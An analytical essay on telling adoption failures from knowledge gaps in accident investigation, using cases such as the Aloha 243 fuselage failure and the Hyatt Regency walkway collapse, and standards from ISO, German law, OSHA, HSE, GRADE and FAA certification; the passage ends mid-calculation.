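# Does calling a failure an adoption failure require an agreed written standard?

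## What the charge of adoption failure claims

After a bridge collapses, an aircraft breaks up or a patient dies in hospital, investigators usually ask whether anyone knew how to prevent it. An adoption failure is a harm that happened because somebody did not apply a known precaution. A precaution is a specific act or design choice that lowers the chance or size of a harm. A knowledge gap is a harm that happened because nobody yet knew how to prevent it. People who allege an adoption failure often meet the objection that the charge is fair only if the field had already agreed on a written standard, such as a building code, an airworthiness rule or a clinical guideline.

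If a doctor today goes from one patient to the next without washing their hands and passes on an infection, that is an adoption failure. In 1700 the same conduct would have been a knowledge gap, because nobody then understood how hands carry disease. Times Higher Education's *Update the standard operating procedure*, a review of a book on medical checklists, mentions unwashed hands as a source of medical mistakes that remain tragically common.

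A careless label misdirects effort, because a knowledge gap needs research while an adoption failure needs enforcement or incentives. Another study of germs, for example, will not make anyone wash their hands. An article in Nuclear Engineering International describes a report from the late 1920s in the files of the chemical company ICI, in which one of its first safety officers announced that most accidents were due to human failing. Persuading people to take more care seemed the obvious remedy. Companies went on exhorting their workers for decades, with tables that blamed human failing for over half of accidents and sometimes for 90%. According to the article, they counted only failings by the injured man or a workmate, and not those of managers and designers.

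### Where the distinction comes from

*Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (Hastings Center Report, December 1975), by the philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre, describes what they took to be the ordinary scientist's view of error. On this view, error comes either from ignorance, meaning the limits of the science of the day, or from ineptitude, meaning wilfulness or negligence, where ambition or impatience overrides care. Harm to a patient from a drug would mean either that pharmacologists did not yet know enough or that the physician failed to act on the best knowledge available.

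Gorovitz and MacIntyre described this view and rejected it as incomplete. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in an oven will melt, because ice cubes hardly differ in any way that interests us. A hurricane also obeys physical laws, but its course depends on its own history and on everything around it, so perfect knowledge of one hurricane would require knowledge of almost everything else. Patients are more like hurricanes. Gorovitz and MacIntyre's example is smallpox vaccination, which is safe "characteristically and for the most part", yet about one person in 1,200 reacts dangerously and nobody can tell beforehand who it will be. They called this third source of error necessary fallibility. Because of it, even a physician who knew every general principle of medicine would sometimes harm a patient. Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, objected that a theory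 that makes some error a necessary result of inductive reasoning has counterintuitive consequences, and looked for a different foundation.

Injury does not prove culpability, and this practical point in the essay holds whatever one thinks of the metaphysics. A doctor can do everything right and still hurt the patient, or break the rules without doing any harm.

The surgeon Atul Gawande read the essay during his training and popularized the distinction in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). In a passage that The Health Care Blog (2010) quotes, he argues that ignorance governed people's lives for most of history, but that the main problem in modern health care has become ineptitude, the failure to apply what we know "consistently and correctly". Farnam Street's *Atul Gawande* quotes his view that people can forgive failures of ignorance, but that when the knowledge exists and somebody misapplies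 it, "it is difficult not to be infuriated."

The philosophers used "ineptitude" to mean wilful or negligent failure. Gawande also applies it to honest mistakes by skilled, overloaded surgeons, and his remedy is a checklist, which punishes nobody. His usage is closer to "adoption failure", which describes how a harm came about, not whether anyone deserves blame for it. People often get angry before anyone has asked about blame.

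Barry Turner, a British sociologist, started from disasters rather than individual error. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he studied 84 British accident inquiry reports covering ten years, according to the blog essay *The Failure of Foresight* (2022). His model has six stages. It begins with a society's accepted beliefs about hazards and the related precautions set out in laws, codes and custom. During an incubation period, often lasting years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A precipitating event then reveals them, and the disaster itself follows immediately. The last two stages are rescue and improvised adjustment, then a revision of the beliefs and precautions. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000) returned to the model in *Man-made disasters*, after Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

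Turner called such a disaster a failure of foresight, the collapse of precautions that people had until then regarded as adequate. Neither label fits this comfortably, because everyone may have applied every accepted precaution and those precautions were not good enough. The retrospective essay *Barry Turner* lists his reasons why the danger signs go unnoticed: false assumptions, trouble handling information in complicated situations, reluctance to fear the worst, and regulations so obscure or out of date that breaking them attracts no attention. In *Disaster Incubation*, Ansell relays a similar list, which includes information that is completely unknown, information that somebody noted without appreciating it, and bad news that never reached senior managers. Some people in an organisation can therefore know something that others there do not.

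Turner's phrase still suggests that somebody could have foreseen the disaster. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, denies that this is always true. He defines an "epistemic accident" as one caused by a technological assumption that proves false even though there were good reasons to hold it beforehand. This is almost a definition of the knowledge gap.

His case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had believed that fatigue cracks in the metal grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them, and that if the skin tore, straps built into it would confine the tear to a small flap. Boeing had tested the first belief by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks.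 But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, its metal sheets had separated where the bonding was poor, and salt water had seeped between them.

### Two versions of the requirement

The objection that a charge of adoption failure needs an agreed written standard has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the charge is never justified without such a standard. In the weak version, a written standard makes it possible to check the charge, and an accuser without one must prove by other evidence that the precaution was known.

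The best argument for the strong version is that it limits which precautions an accuser can cite. After any disaster, there is some precaution that would have prevented it, and usually somebody once recommended it. An accuser who can choose freely among past recommendations can usually find one. A dated document prevents this, and it also gives people fair notice of what others expect of them. Gorovitz and MacIntyre give the strong version some support. They wanted the medical profession to specify its canons of good practice as well as it could. Once it had done so, they held, whether a doctor had honoured them "becomes a simple matter of fact", to which the patient's fate is irrelevant. They also described malpractice as a formal violation of rules, procedures or canons, which implies that there can be no malpractice where none of these exist.

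That argument is weaker than it seems, because a canon of practice need not be a published document and an adoption failure is not the same as malpractice. By definition, an adoption failure requires that somebody knew of the precaution. Writing is evidence of that knowledge, often the best evidence, but people know many things that no recognised body has written down, and they don't need a code to know not to leave a toddler alone beside a full bath.

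The strong version also has the awkward consequence that an industry could protect itself from the charge by never writing a standard. Turner wrote that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise and set out the precautions they think necessary. Under the strong version, the groups that write the rules would therefore also decide what counts as a failure to follow them.

A defender of the strong version can answer that bathtubs are too easy a case. In a technical field competent people disagree about what works, and "everybody knew" usually describes only the speaker's own circle. This difficulty is real, and the two versions differ over it. If research reports, internal warnings, test results or the habits of other firms can sometimes establish that a precaution was known and known to work, the strong version is false and the weak one correctly describes what the accuser has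 to show. If such evidence can never settle the matter, the strong version holds in practice, however adoption failure is defined. The question is most pressing in young fields such as AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) observes that industry practice becomes the baseline when there is no mature standard to measure against. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), by contrast, treats AI systems as not so novel and the lessons of other dangerous industries as simply unlearned.

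### The six questions

Downer admits that he cannot offer a straightforward rubric for telling blameless accidents from culpable ones. A charge of adoption failure has to pass all six questions below, which are best taken in order, though they are not a formula either.

1. What exactly was the precaution? "More care" and "a better safety culture" will not do. The accuser has to name an act or a design choice specific enough that one could look at the record and see whether it happened.
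2. Was it known at that date? Knowledge is unevenly spread, a point that the teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres* draw from Turner's work by asking who is surprised when a disaster comes. So the accuser has to say who knew, and whether the people in charge knew or could readily have found out.
3. How settled was it then? Agreement comes in grades, and a proposal that one engineer has made and nobody has tested is a long way from something competent people agree on and know to work.
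4. Did it apply to this actor? A precaution meant for airlines may not bind the manufacturer, and one designed for hospitals may make no sense in an ambulance.
5. Was it feasible? The actor needed the means, the time and the authority to carry it out. An inconvenient precaution is still feasible.
6. Would it have prevented or reduced the harm? A missed precaution that would have made no difference may still be a fault, but it is not the reason for the harm.

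Knowing the outcome makes precautions look more obvious than they were, and Turner himself cautioned that "Not every failure which is obvious now, would be obvious before the disaster."

Much depends on the opening question, as the Aloha accident shows. The US National Transportation Safety Board found the airline's maintenance programme deficient. On that reading, the precaution was to inspect the fuselage properly and act on what was found. This precaution was familiar and plainly applied to an airline. The last question is the doubtful one, because in Downer's account even experts looking directly at the small cracks would not have known what they meant.

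If the precaution was instead to test old, corroded, badly bonded fuselages for small cracks that join up into a long one, the charge applies to the manufacturer rather than the airline. It is then weaker on the second question, since the theory of the time gave engineers little reason to think of such a test. The regulator is a third possible target. Aloha protested that its aircraft had met every relevant requirement of the US Federal Aviation Administration. If that was so, and the requirements were inadequate, the charge may apply to the people who wrote them. Downer concedes that not everyone will accept his reading of the accident. Some of that disagreement is about metal fatigue, but some of it comes from people having different precautions in mind.

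Whether a loss counts as an adoption failure also depends on when it happened. In 1954 metal fatigue brought down a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, and investigators could not work out the cause because the wreck lay under the sea. Less than three months later a second Comet failed in the same way. Investigators recovered the wreckage only after that second crash, and found that stress gathered at the corners of the square windows. Airliners have had oval windows ever since. Neither loss looks like a failure to adopt oval windows, because nobody yet knew they were needed. A designer who put square windows in a pressurised airliner today could not plead the same ignorance. Whether the Comets should have returned to service before anyone had explained the first crash is a separate charge, because it concerns a different precaution.

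### The verdicts

Five verdicts are possible.

| Verdict | When it fits | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption failure | The charge passes all six questions | Enforcement, incentives, or an aid such as a checklist |
| Knowledge gap | Nobody yet knew how to prevent the harm | Research and testing |
| Standard-setting failure | The body responsible for a rule left it missing, outdated or wrong | A new rule, or a change in how the body makes its rules |
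| Mixed | Different causes, or different actors, earn different labels | A remedy for each part |
| Undetermined | The evidence does not answer one or more of the questions | More investigation, and better records next time |

A failed charge of adoption failure does not show that the problem was a knowledge gap. If the precaution was well known but someone else was obliged to take it, the accuser has blamed the wrong party. If everyone knew what to do but nobody could afford it, research will help only by making the precaution cheaper. None of the five applies yet if the complaint does not specify a precaution.

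Mixed verdicts ought to be common. Turner found that disasters incubate for years, and the many people involved over that time are unlikely to have all known the same things. A regulator may have left a rule out of date while an operator ignored the part of it that was still sound. Identifying both failures is more useful than arguing over which was the real cause.

The table has no row for necessary fallibility. When a sound vaccine, properly given, injures a patient in rare cases, the definition classes the injury as a knowledge gap because nobody knew how to prevent it. But if Gorovitz and MacIntyre are right, research will shrink this kind of gap without ever closing it. They separated compensation from fault and sketched two policies for such injuries without choosing between them. One would pay the injured patient as part of the cost of care. The other would treat the injury as a kind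 of natural disaster, which entitles nobody to payment.

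## How to establish how settled a practice was

The third of the six questions is how settled a precaution was at the time, which is usually a matter of degree. By the time of the accident, one engineer may have proposed it at a conference, a few leading firms may have used it, or a committee may have been halfway through writing it down. Engineers, regulators and doctors have all defined such degrees for their own work, and an investigator can use their definitions as a firmer basis for judgment than the claim that "everybody knew".

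The definitions measure three different things: agreement (whether competent people accept the precaution), precision (whether someone could check that the actor took it) and proof (whether there is evidence that it works). For centuries most European physicians agreed on bloodletting, and their manuals gave exact instructions for it, but it did most patients no good. Everyone agrees with "drive carefully", but it is too vague to check. A drug that has just done well in a large trial has proof and a precise dose, though most doctors may not have heard of it yet.

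A precaution is a settled practice if competent people in the field agree on it and have proof that it works. It must also be precise enough for an accuser to name, but it doesn't have to be published.

### How a committee reaches consensus

A codified standard is a practice that a recognised body has written down precisely enough to check conduct against. The two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define "standard" and other basic terms in Guide 2. According to The Kitbag's blog post *Who can write a standard?*, two requirements in that definition confuse people, consensus and approval by a recognised body.

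Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the definition of consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note in the entry, consensus need not imply unanimity.

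Under this definition, neither one stubborn delegate nor a large group that dislikes a minor clause can block a standard. But a majority cannot simply outvote the manufacturers or the trade unions if they keep objecting on a point of substance. ISO/IEC procedural rules therefore require committees to resolve substantial objections. Someone still has to decide whose interests are important. If no one consulted the people who live beside a chemical plant, their lack of objection does not show that they agree.

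Under the ISO/IEC procedure, a member proposes the work and the committee votes on whether to take it up. At the preparatory stage, a small group of experts writes a working draft. At the committee stage, the committee's national delegations debate a committee draft until they reach consensus. At the enquiry stage, the national standards bodies invite public comment at home and vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, it puts a final draft to a second ballot at the approval stage. After publication, the committee reviews the standard at least every five years and confirms, revises or withdraws it.

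These stages leave dated records. If an accident happened while a draft was out for comment, no codified standard existed yet, but the draft proves that a group of specialists knew of the precaution and could describe it. The comments show who objected and why. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, from an American industry group, notes that a comment can be the technical justification for a negative vote. An objection that a new valve costs too much bears on whether the precaution was feasible, while an objection that it jams under pressure is a reason to doubt that it works.

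Guide 2's definition does not require any testing. Committees of engineers usually look at test results and accident records, and a delegate with contrary data can delay a draft for a long time. But consensus alone does not show that a precaution was proven, so someone who wants to know has to find the evidence the committee used.

Committees also often act after people have died. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated several fatal tower crane accidents, issued safety alerts and ran experiments on the mechanical failures. Its discussions with the industry identified gaps in the existing safety standards. The regulator and industry experts then agreed on good practice, which led to a revised British Standard code of practice. An accuser cannot cite the revised code against someone who operated a crane before it was published, but the earlier alerts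 may show that the operator could have known of a particular precaution.

### The three German tiers

German legislators often leave technical detail out of a statute and refer instead to a level of technical knowledge. According to an article from DVGW, the technical association of the German gas and water industry, legal writers have counted about forty such formulas in current law. The article says the Federal Constitutional Court brought order to them by setting out three tiers in its 1978 Kalkar decision.

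Kalkar was the site of a planned fast breeder reactor, a newer type of nuclear plant. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Kalkar Case I*, the operator received a licence in 1972 and a farm owner challenged it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court held that parliament could use such an open phrase even for such a dangerous technology. In the English translation published by the University of Texas School of Law, the judges stressed that the reactor was only a prototype and warned that new developments might require the legislature to re-examine its policy.

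To explain the statute's wording, the court compared it with two less demanding formulas.

*Generally recognised rules of technology* are the least demanding. An official or judge only has to establish the prevailing opinion among practitioners in the field. Practitioners must accept the rule, and experience must have confirmed it. The drawback, according to the court, is that the law always lags behind technical development. Some German writers hold that the acceptance must also be public. DVGW treats a procedure for public objections as a core element of such rules, and reports the criticism that government expert committees lack one.

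*The state of the art* bases the test on the most advanced technology. Most practitioners need not have adopted the precaution, so officials can no longer settle the matter by asking what they think. Officials have to resolve the engineers' disagreements and decide for themselves what is technically necessary, appropriate and avoidable. There must still be good evidence that the precaution is practicable. German pollution law, for example, requires advanced processes whose practical suitability appears assured. A filter that has run successfully at one plant could meet that test even if the rest of the industry doesn't use it yet.

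*The state of science and technology*, the formula for nuclear plants, requires whatever precaution the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, even if practitioners haven't agreed on it or used it before. If engineers cannot yet build the safeguard, the authority must refuse the licence.

Scientists may disagree about what the latest knowledge shows. In a 1985 case about a planned reactor at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court held that judges should not replace the licensing authority's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a later court filing published by the anti-nuclear physicians' group, quotes this ruling. The Constitutional Court had also accepted in Kalkar that no statute can exclude every danger. Citizens have to bear the risks that remain beyond the limits of human knowledge.

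The tiers are tests for licensing a plant before anything has gone wrong, so they can't be applied directly to blame after an accident. At the top tier, a single persuasive recent study could be enough to make a precaution necessary, and few accidents would then count as knowledge gaps. The tiers are more useful for deciding how far a particular actor had to keep up with new knowledge. A reactor operator in Germany takes on a duty to follow current research, while a plumber has to know what other competent plumbers know. The same evidence of how settled a precaution was may therefore support a charge against the operator but not the plumber.

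### Good practice in the United States and Britain

The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, uses a looser phrase. It requires employers at plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but it does not list those practices. Galassi (2016), in *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, explained to inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) where to look for them.

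He named codes that governments have widely adopted, such as the National Electrical Code, and consensus documents, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for process piping. The body that drafts a consensus document must show that its committee is diverse and broadly representative. He also accepted manufacturers' recommendations and documents that an industry had written without a full consensus procedure, such as the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets on handling chlorine. He said the order of the list implied no hierarchy. The employer chooses which practices to follow, and two documents with slightly different requirements may both be acceptable. For example, an employer installing relief valves can follow either an American petroleum industry practice or an ISO standard.

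An employer may write its own internal standard, for instance because its equipment is unique or the published codes are out of date. But writing a rule down does not make it good practice. Galassi told inspectors to check whether the internal rule reflects what the field recognises. The same check applies to a safety policy that an AI developer has written for itself.

Galassi also distinguished "shall" from "should". If an employer departs from an applicable "shall" in the code it has chosen, OSHA presumes a violation, which the employer can then try to rebut by justifying the departure. If it departs from a "should", OSHA does not presume one, and the inspector has to judge whether the employer's alternative was good practice. Precautions in the same document can therefore have different standing, so an accuser ought to quote the exact clause.

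Inspectors must record when the employer installed and modified the equipment, and which edition of the code the employer had selected. They must also check that the code covers that type of equipment. Galassi warned that inspectors had sometimes cited petroleum industry documents on relief valves against ammonia refrigeration plants.

*Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when an employer applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Written sources include HSE's own codes and guidance, standards bodies' publications and guidance agreed by a trade federation. HSE also accepts unwritten sources, such as an industry's "well-defined and established" practice, if someone can specify it clearly.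 HSE (2025) was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor updates in 2003.

HSE, a national regulator, has for years been willing to measure employers against unwritten practices, which counts against the strong version of the written-standard requirement. A defender of the strong version could reply that HSE has to recognise the practice, and may do so only after the accident, too late to give anyone fair notice. That reply has some merit, so the accuser needs dated evidence that the industry followed the practice before the accident, such as training material or purchase records.

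Good practice differs from best practice, which in HSE's usage normally means more than the legal minimum. A precaution is not necessarily good practice just because the most careful firm in the industry took it. Where one event could harm large numbers of people, HSE may require more than good practice. Employers must then look for other ways to reduce the risk and adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

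HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (2013) sorts standards by authority. A "defined" standard comes from legislation or an approved code. An "established" standard comes from other codes linked to legislation, or from published or commonly known levels of performance. An "interpretative" standard is one that HSE's specialists hold but have not generally published, or that an inspector works out from first principles. Enforcement is expected to be firmer when the standard is better established. Prosecution without earlier advice or a lesser sanction normally requires both a high risk and an extreme failure to meet a clear, well-known standard. An employer with no published standard to consult can still be at fault, but can expect milder treatment.

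A less authoritative source can also be more precise. In HSE's example, the law requires lighting that is "suitable and sufficient", while guidance for a particular sector may set a figure in lux, the unit of illumination. Although the guidance has less authority than the law, HSE tells inspectors to use the figure because it better describes what the employer has to do.

### Whether the precaution works

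Medicine has the most explicit method for separating proof from agreement. Guideline panels in many countries use GRADE, which an international working group began developing in 2000. They rate the certainty of the evidence separately from how strongly they recommend the treatment. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, gives four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Assessors consider whether the studies were biased, whether their results conflict, whether they tested the right question on the right people, whether the estimates are imprecise, and whether unfavourable studies went unpublished.

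A recommendation is either strong or weak (also called conditional). Its strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, side effects, costs and patients' wishes. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a patient who has had a first deep-vein blood clot with no obvious cause. Good randomised trials show that long-term use of the anticoagulant warfarin makes another clot less likely but increases the risk of bleeding. Informed patients will make different choices, so a panel should recommend it only weakly despite the high-quality evidence.

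No randomised trial had compared giving antibiotics quickly with giving them less urgently for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Panels would very probably still make a strong recommendation for speed, because the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks for most patients. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) advises panels generally to make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate, except in special circumstances.

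According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a strong recommendation means that all or almost all people would choose the treatment, and a weak one means that doctor and patient need to decide together. A doctor who stops warfarin after deciding with the patient has not failed to adopt anything, however good the trials were. But the lack of a trial does not excuse a doctor who delays antibiotics for a patient with sepsis.

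Engineers rarely have randomised trials, but they can ask the same questions about their own evidence. In GRADE's terms, Boeing's fuselage test before the Aloha accident was indirect evidence, because it used a new section, whereas the aircraft that failed was old.

### The grades in one table

The table runs from a published proposal to a binding rule. Custom means what most practitioners in a field actually do.

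| Grade | Who has accepted it | How precise it is | What it shows about whether the precaution works | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published proposal | Its author, perhaps a few others | Anything from a sketch to a full design | Only what the author's own evidence supports | Papers, conference talks, early drafts of standards |
| Expert agreement | Most competent people who have studied the problem | Often loose | A good deal, if the experts relied on tests or trials | Reviews, panel reports, comments on drafts |
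| Common practice (custom) | Most practitioners, by their conduct | High if firms do it in the same way | Something, if users have compared results; habit alone shows little | Manuals, training material, purchase records |
| Voluntary standard | A committee of interested parties and a recognised body | Usually high, but check "shall" and "should" | As much as the committee's evidence does | The edition current on the date, ballot comments |
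| Binding rule | A legislature or regulator | From exact limits to "suitable and sufficient" | Nothing by itself | Statutes, regulations, licence conditions |

A precaution need not pass through the rows in order. A legislature can impose a rule that most experts think useless, and an industry can follow a custom that nobody has examined, which is one reason courts do not treat custom as conclusive. Germany's "generally recognised rules" combine expert agreement with common practice, while its "state of science and technology" can include a published proposal if the science behind it is good enough. HSE can count a precaution as good practice once it is common practice.

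For most actors, a published proposal is not enough to support a charge of adoption failure. Expert agreement can be enough if the experts had good evidence and described the precaution precisely. A binding rule removes any doubt about what the actor was obliged to do, but an accuser still has to prove that compliance would have prevented the harm.

### Welding fume in 2015 and 2020

Suppose a small British workshop welds low-carbon steel indoors all day with only an open door for ventilation, and one of its welders develops lung cancer. The missing precaution is a local extraction system, which draws the fume away at the source.

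HSE reports that people had long known that welding fume could cause asthma and a short illness called metal fume fever, and that fume from stainless steel could cause cancer. In 2018 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer produced new evidence that fume from low-carbon steel could cause cancer too. HSE responded with new guidance, a campaign of inspections and a safety alert in February 2019, in which it told employers that general ventilation was not enough for welding indoors.

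In 2015, extracting fumes from low-carbon steel as a precaution against cancer was at most a published proposal. The workshop's lack of extraction that year was therefore not an adoption failure, and its failure to address the cancer risk was probably a knowledge gap. By 2020, experts agreed on the precaution, and inspectors were using the regulator's precise published guidance to enforce a general legal duty to control hazardous fumes. This placed the practice close to the bottom row of the table. If a workshop still relied on an open door, there would be a strong case for calling that an adoption failure, subject to the questions about feasibility and effect.

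The months between the agency's finding and HSE's alert are harder to judge. A shipyard with its own occupational health staff could have been expected to notice the finding, but a workshop with three employees probably could not. The judgment also depends on which harm occurred. If the welder had developed asthma instead, the charge against the workshop in 2015 would be much stronger, because that danger had long been known.

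Lung cancer also takes years to develop, so a tumour that doctors found in 2020 would result more from fume breathed in earlier decades than from anything the workshop did after the alert. The investigator has to judge how settled the precaution was when the welder breathed the fume, and much of the harm may be due to a knowledge gap that still existed then.

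## Judging conduct against a written standard in building, aviation and medicine

A written standard can answer several of the six questions before a dispute begins. A good one describes an act, sets a threshold, has a date and, sometimes together with a licensing law, identifies who had to act. Building codes come closest to this, and the collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City shows how much they can settle.

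### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, which had been open for about a year. The collapse killed 114 people, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' ruling on the engineers' licences, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). At the mayor's request, federal engineers investigated the cause and published their findings in the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

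The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. Each rested on hollow steel beams, called box beams, and steel rods from the roof passed through the ends of these beams. A nut and washer under each beam held it on the rod. In the original design, each rod ran in one piece from the roof through both walkways, so each nut supported only the beam directly above it.

The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, proposed using two sets of shorter rods instead. One set hung from the roof and held up the fourth-floor walkway, and the other hung from the fourth-floor beams and held up the second-floor walkway. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go to grip the other's ankles. The rope would carry the same weight, but the upper person's hands would carry twice as much.

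The Kansas City Building Code required designers to allow for 100 pounds of people on every square foot of walkway, plus the weight of the structure. For one span of the fourth-floor walkway, that came to about 24,100 pounds of people and 16,500 pounds of structure, or 40,600 pounds. A box beam between two spans carried half of each, so its load equaled one full span. The rods at its two ends shared that load, so each connection had to carry about 20,300 pounds. Because the second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor one, the fourth-floor connection had to carry 40,700 pounds.

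Those are design loads, and a connection built to the code would have held more because the code included a safety factor. The National Bureau of Standards used the lowest factor that could apply, 1.67, and estimated the connection's actual strength by loading copies of it, and pieces of the wreckage, until they failed.

| Fourth-floor connection | Original design (one rod) | As built (two rods) |
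|---|---|---|
| Load the code required it to carry | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Strength expected under the code | at least 33,900 lb | at least 68,000 lb |
| Strength estimated from tests | about 20,500 lb | about 18,600 lb on average |
| Share of the expected strength | about 60% | about 27% |

The original design was already too weak, and the change of rods made it much weaker. On the night of the collapse, the most heavily loaded connection carried about 21,400 pounds, roughly half of what the code required it to be able to carry. The walkways' own weight accounted for 18,900 pounds of this. Investigators concluded from a television crew's videotape that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. Some guests may have been dancing, but the Bureau calculated that this would have added little to the load. It also found that the materials and workmanship were not to blame.

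### The charge against the engineers

Daniel Duncan of the engineering firm G.C.E. International was the project engineer, and his supervisor there, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the structural drawings. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found grounds for discipline, and Missouri's licensing board revoked the certificates of both men and of the firm. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988.

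The six questions concern the collapse rather than the licences, but the two inquiries supply answers to all of them.

1. *What was the precaution?* The engineers should have worked out whether the connection could carry the code's load before approving it, and strengthened it if it could not. The steel specification behind the code required stiffeners where a concentrated load would otherwise overstress a beam. The drawings showed neither stiffeners nor bearing plates, which spread such a load.
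2. *Was it known?* Yes. The project's own specifications cited the steel specification by name. The steel industry's manual contained no ready-made design for this type of connection, but that was a reason to analyse or test it.
3. *How settled was it?* It was a binding rule. The city had adopted the 1976 edition of the Uniform Building Code with minor exceptions, and this was in force when officials reviewed the hotel's plans in 1978.
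4. *Did it apply to this actor?* The engineers said that, by custom, fabricators designed such connections. Missouri's licensing statute made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed part of it in writing, and Gillum had not done so.
5. *Was it feasible?* The calculation was ordinary engineering work, and the engineers had a paid opportunity to do it. When the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner gave the firm an additional fee to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the suspended bridges were satisfactory.
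6. *Would it have prevented the harm?* A connection that met the code would have held at least 68,000 pounds, more than three times the load that night.

The collapse was therefore an adoption failure. The fourth question was the hardest, and the code alone could not have answered it. Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design the connections. Havens had engineers who could have done so, but it took Duncan's drawings to mean that he already had. Apparently nobody did the calculation. Without the statute, an investigator would have had to decide what engineers and fabricators normally expected of each other, and might have reached a mixed verdict.

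The court refused to consider the custom, holding that a custom contrary to a statute "must give way to the law". It also held that the statute and the building code made expert testimony on acceptable engineering practice unnecessary. This is a practical advantage of a written standard, because without one both sides can call experts, who may disagree about what a competent engineer would have done.

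The Missouri Court of Appeals also held that the engineers would have been open to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. The third-floor walkway, which hung separately, stayed up although its connections had only about 53% of the strength expected under the code. Its design broke the same rules, but it caused no harm and so was not an adoption failure as defined here. Discipline also required the commission to find a "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which is not needed to call something an adoption failure.

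An accuser would have a stronger case citing the missing calculation than blaming the change of rods alone, because the code required adequate strength under either arrangement but no rule required single rods. Two rods would have been acceptable with a strong enough connection. The National Bureau of Standards did conclude that the original arrangement, though it broke the code, would have held the people on the walkways that night, so keeping the single rods would have prevented the collapse.

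### One in a billion per flight hour

Engineers can measure the strength of a walkway connection in pounds, but an airliner's systems can fail in so many combinations that regulators instead limit how likely each dangerous outcome may be. In the United States, the main rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), which covers the equipment and systems of large passenger and cargo aircraft.

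A manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft design must identify how its systems could fail and classify each failure by its worst effects. The more severe the effects, the less likely the failure must be. The rule states these limits in words, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives numbers for them in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit in words | Guidance figure per flight hour |
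|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

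The figures are averages over the whole life of an aircraft type. Analysts calculate each one by dividing the number of times they expect the failure to occur in all aircraft of that type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Under the guidance, a result up to three times the limit at the bottom of the table can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The limit for catastrophic failures came from the British authorities who certified Concorde. They wanted all catastrophic system failures together to occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which allowed each to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the figures because aircraft designed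 to them have had an acceptable safety record. Since the hundred was an assumption, one in a billion is not a natural boundary between safe and unsafe designs.

The number also does not determine whether a manufacturer complied. The FAA guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer can propose another way of showing that it has met the rule. A calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure does happen. The rule also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and no calculation can satisfy this requirement.

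### When two channels share a cause

Because of the ban on single-failure catastrophes, designers duplicate critical systems. Suppose two computer channels can each control a vital function and the aircraft is lost only if both fail on the same flight. Each channel has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, and both work at take-off. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

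1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

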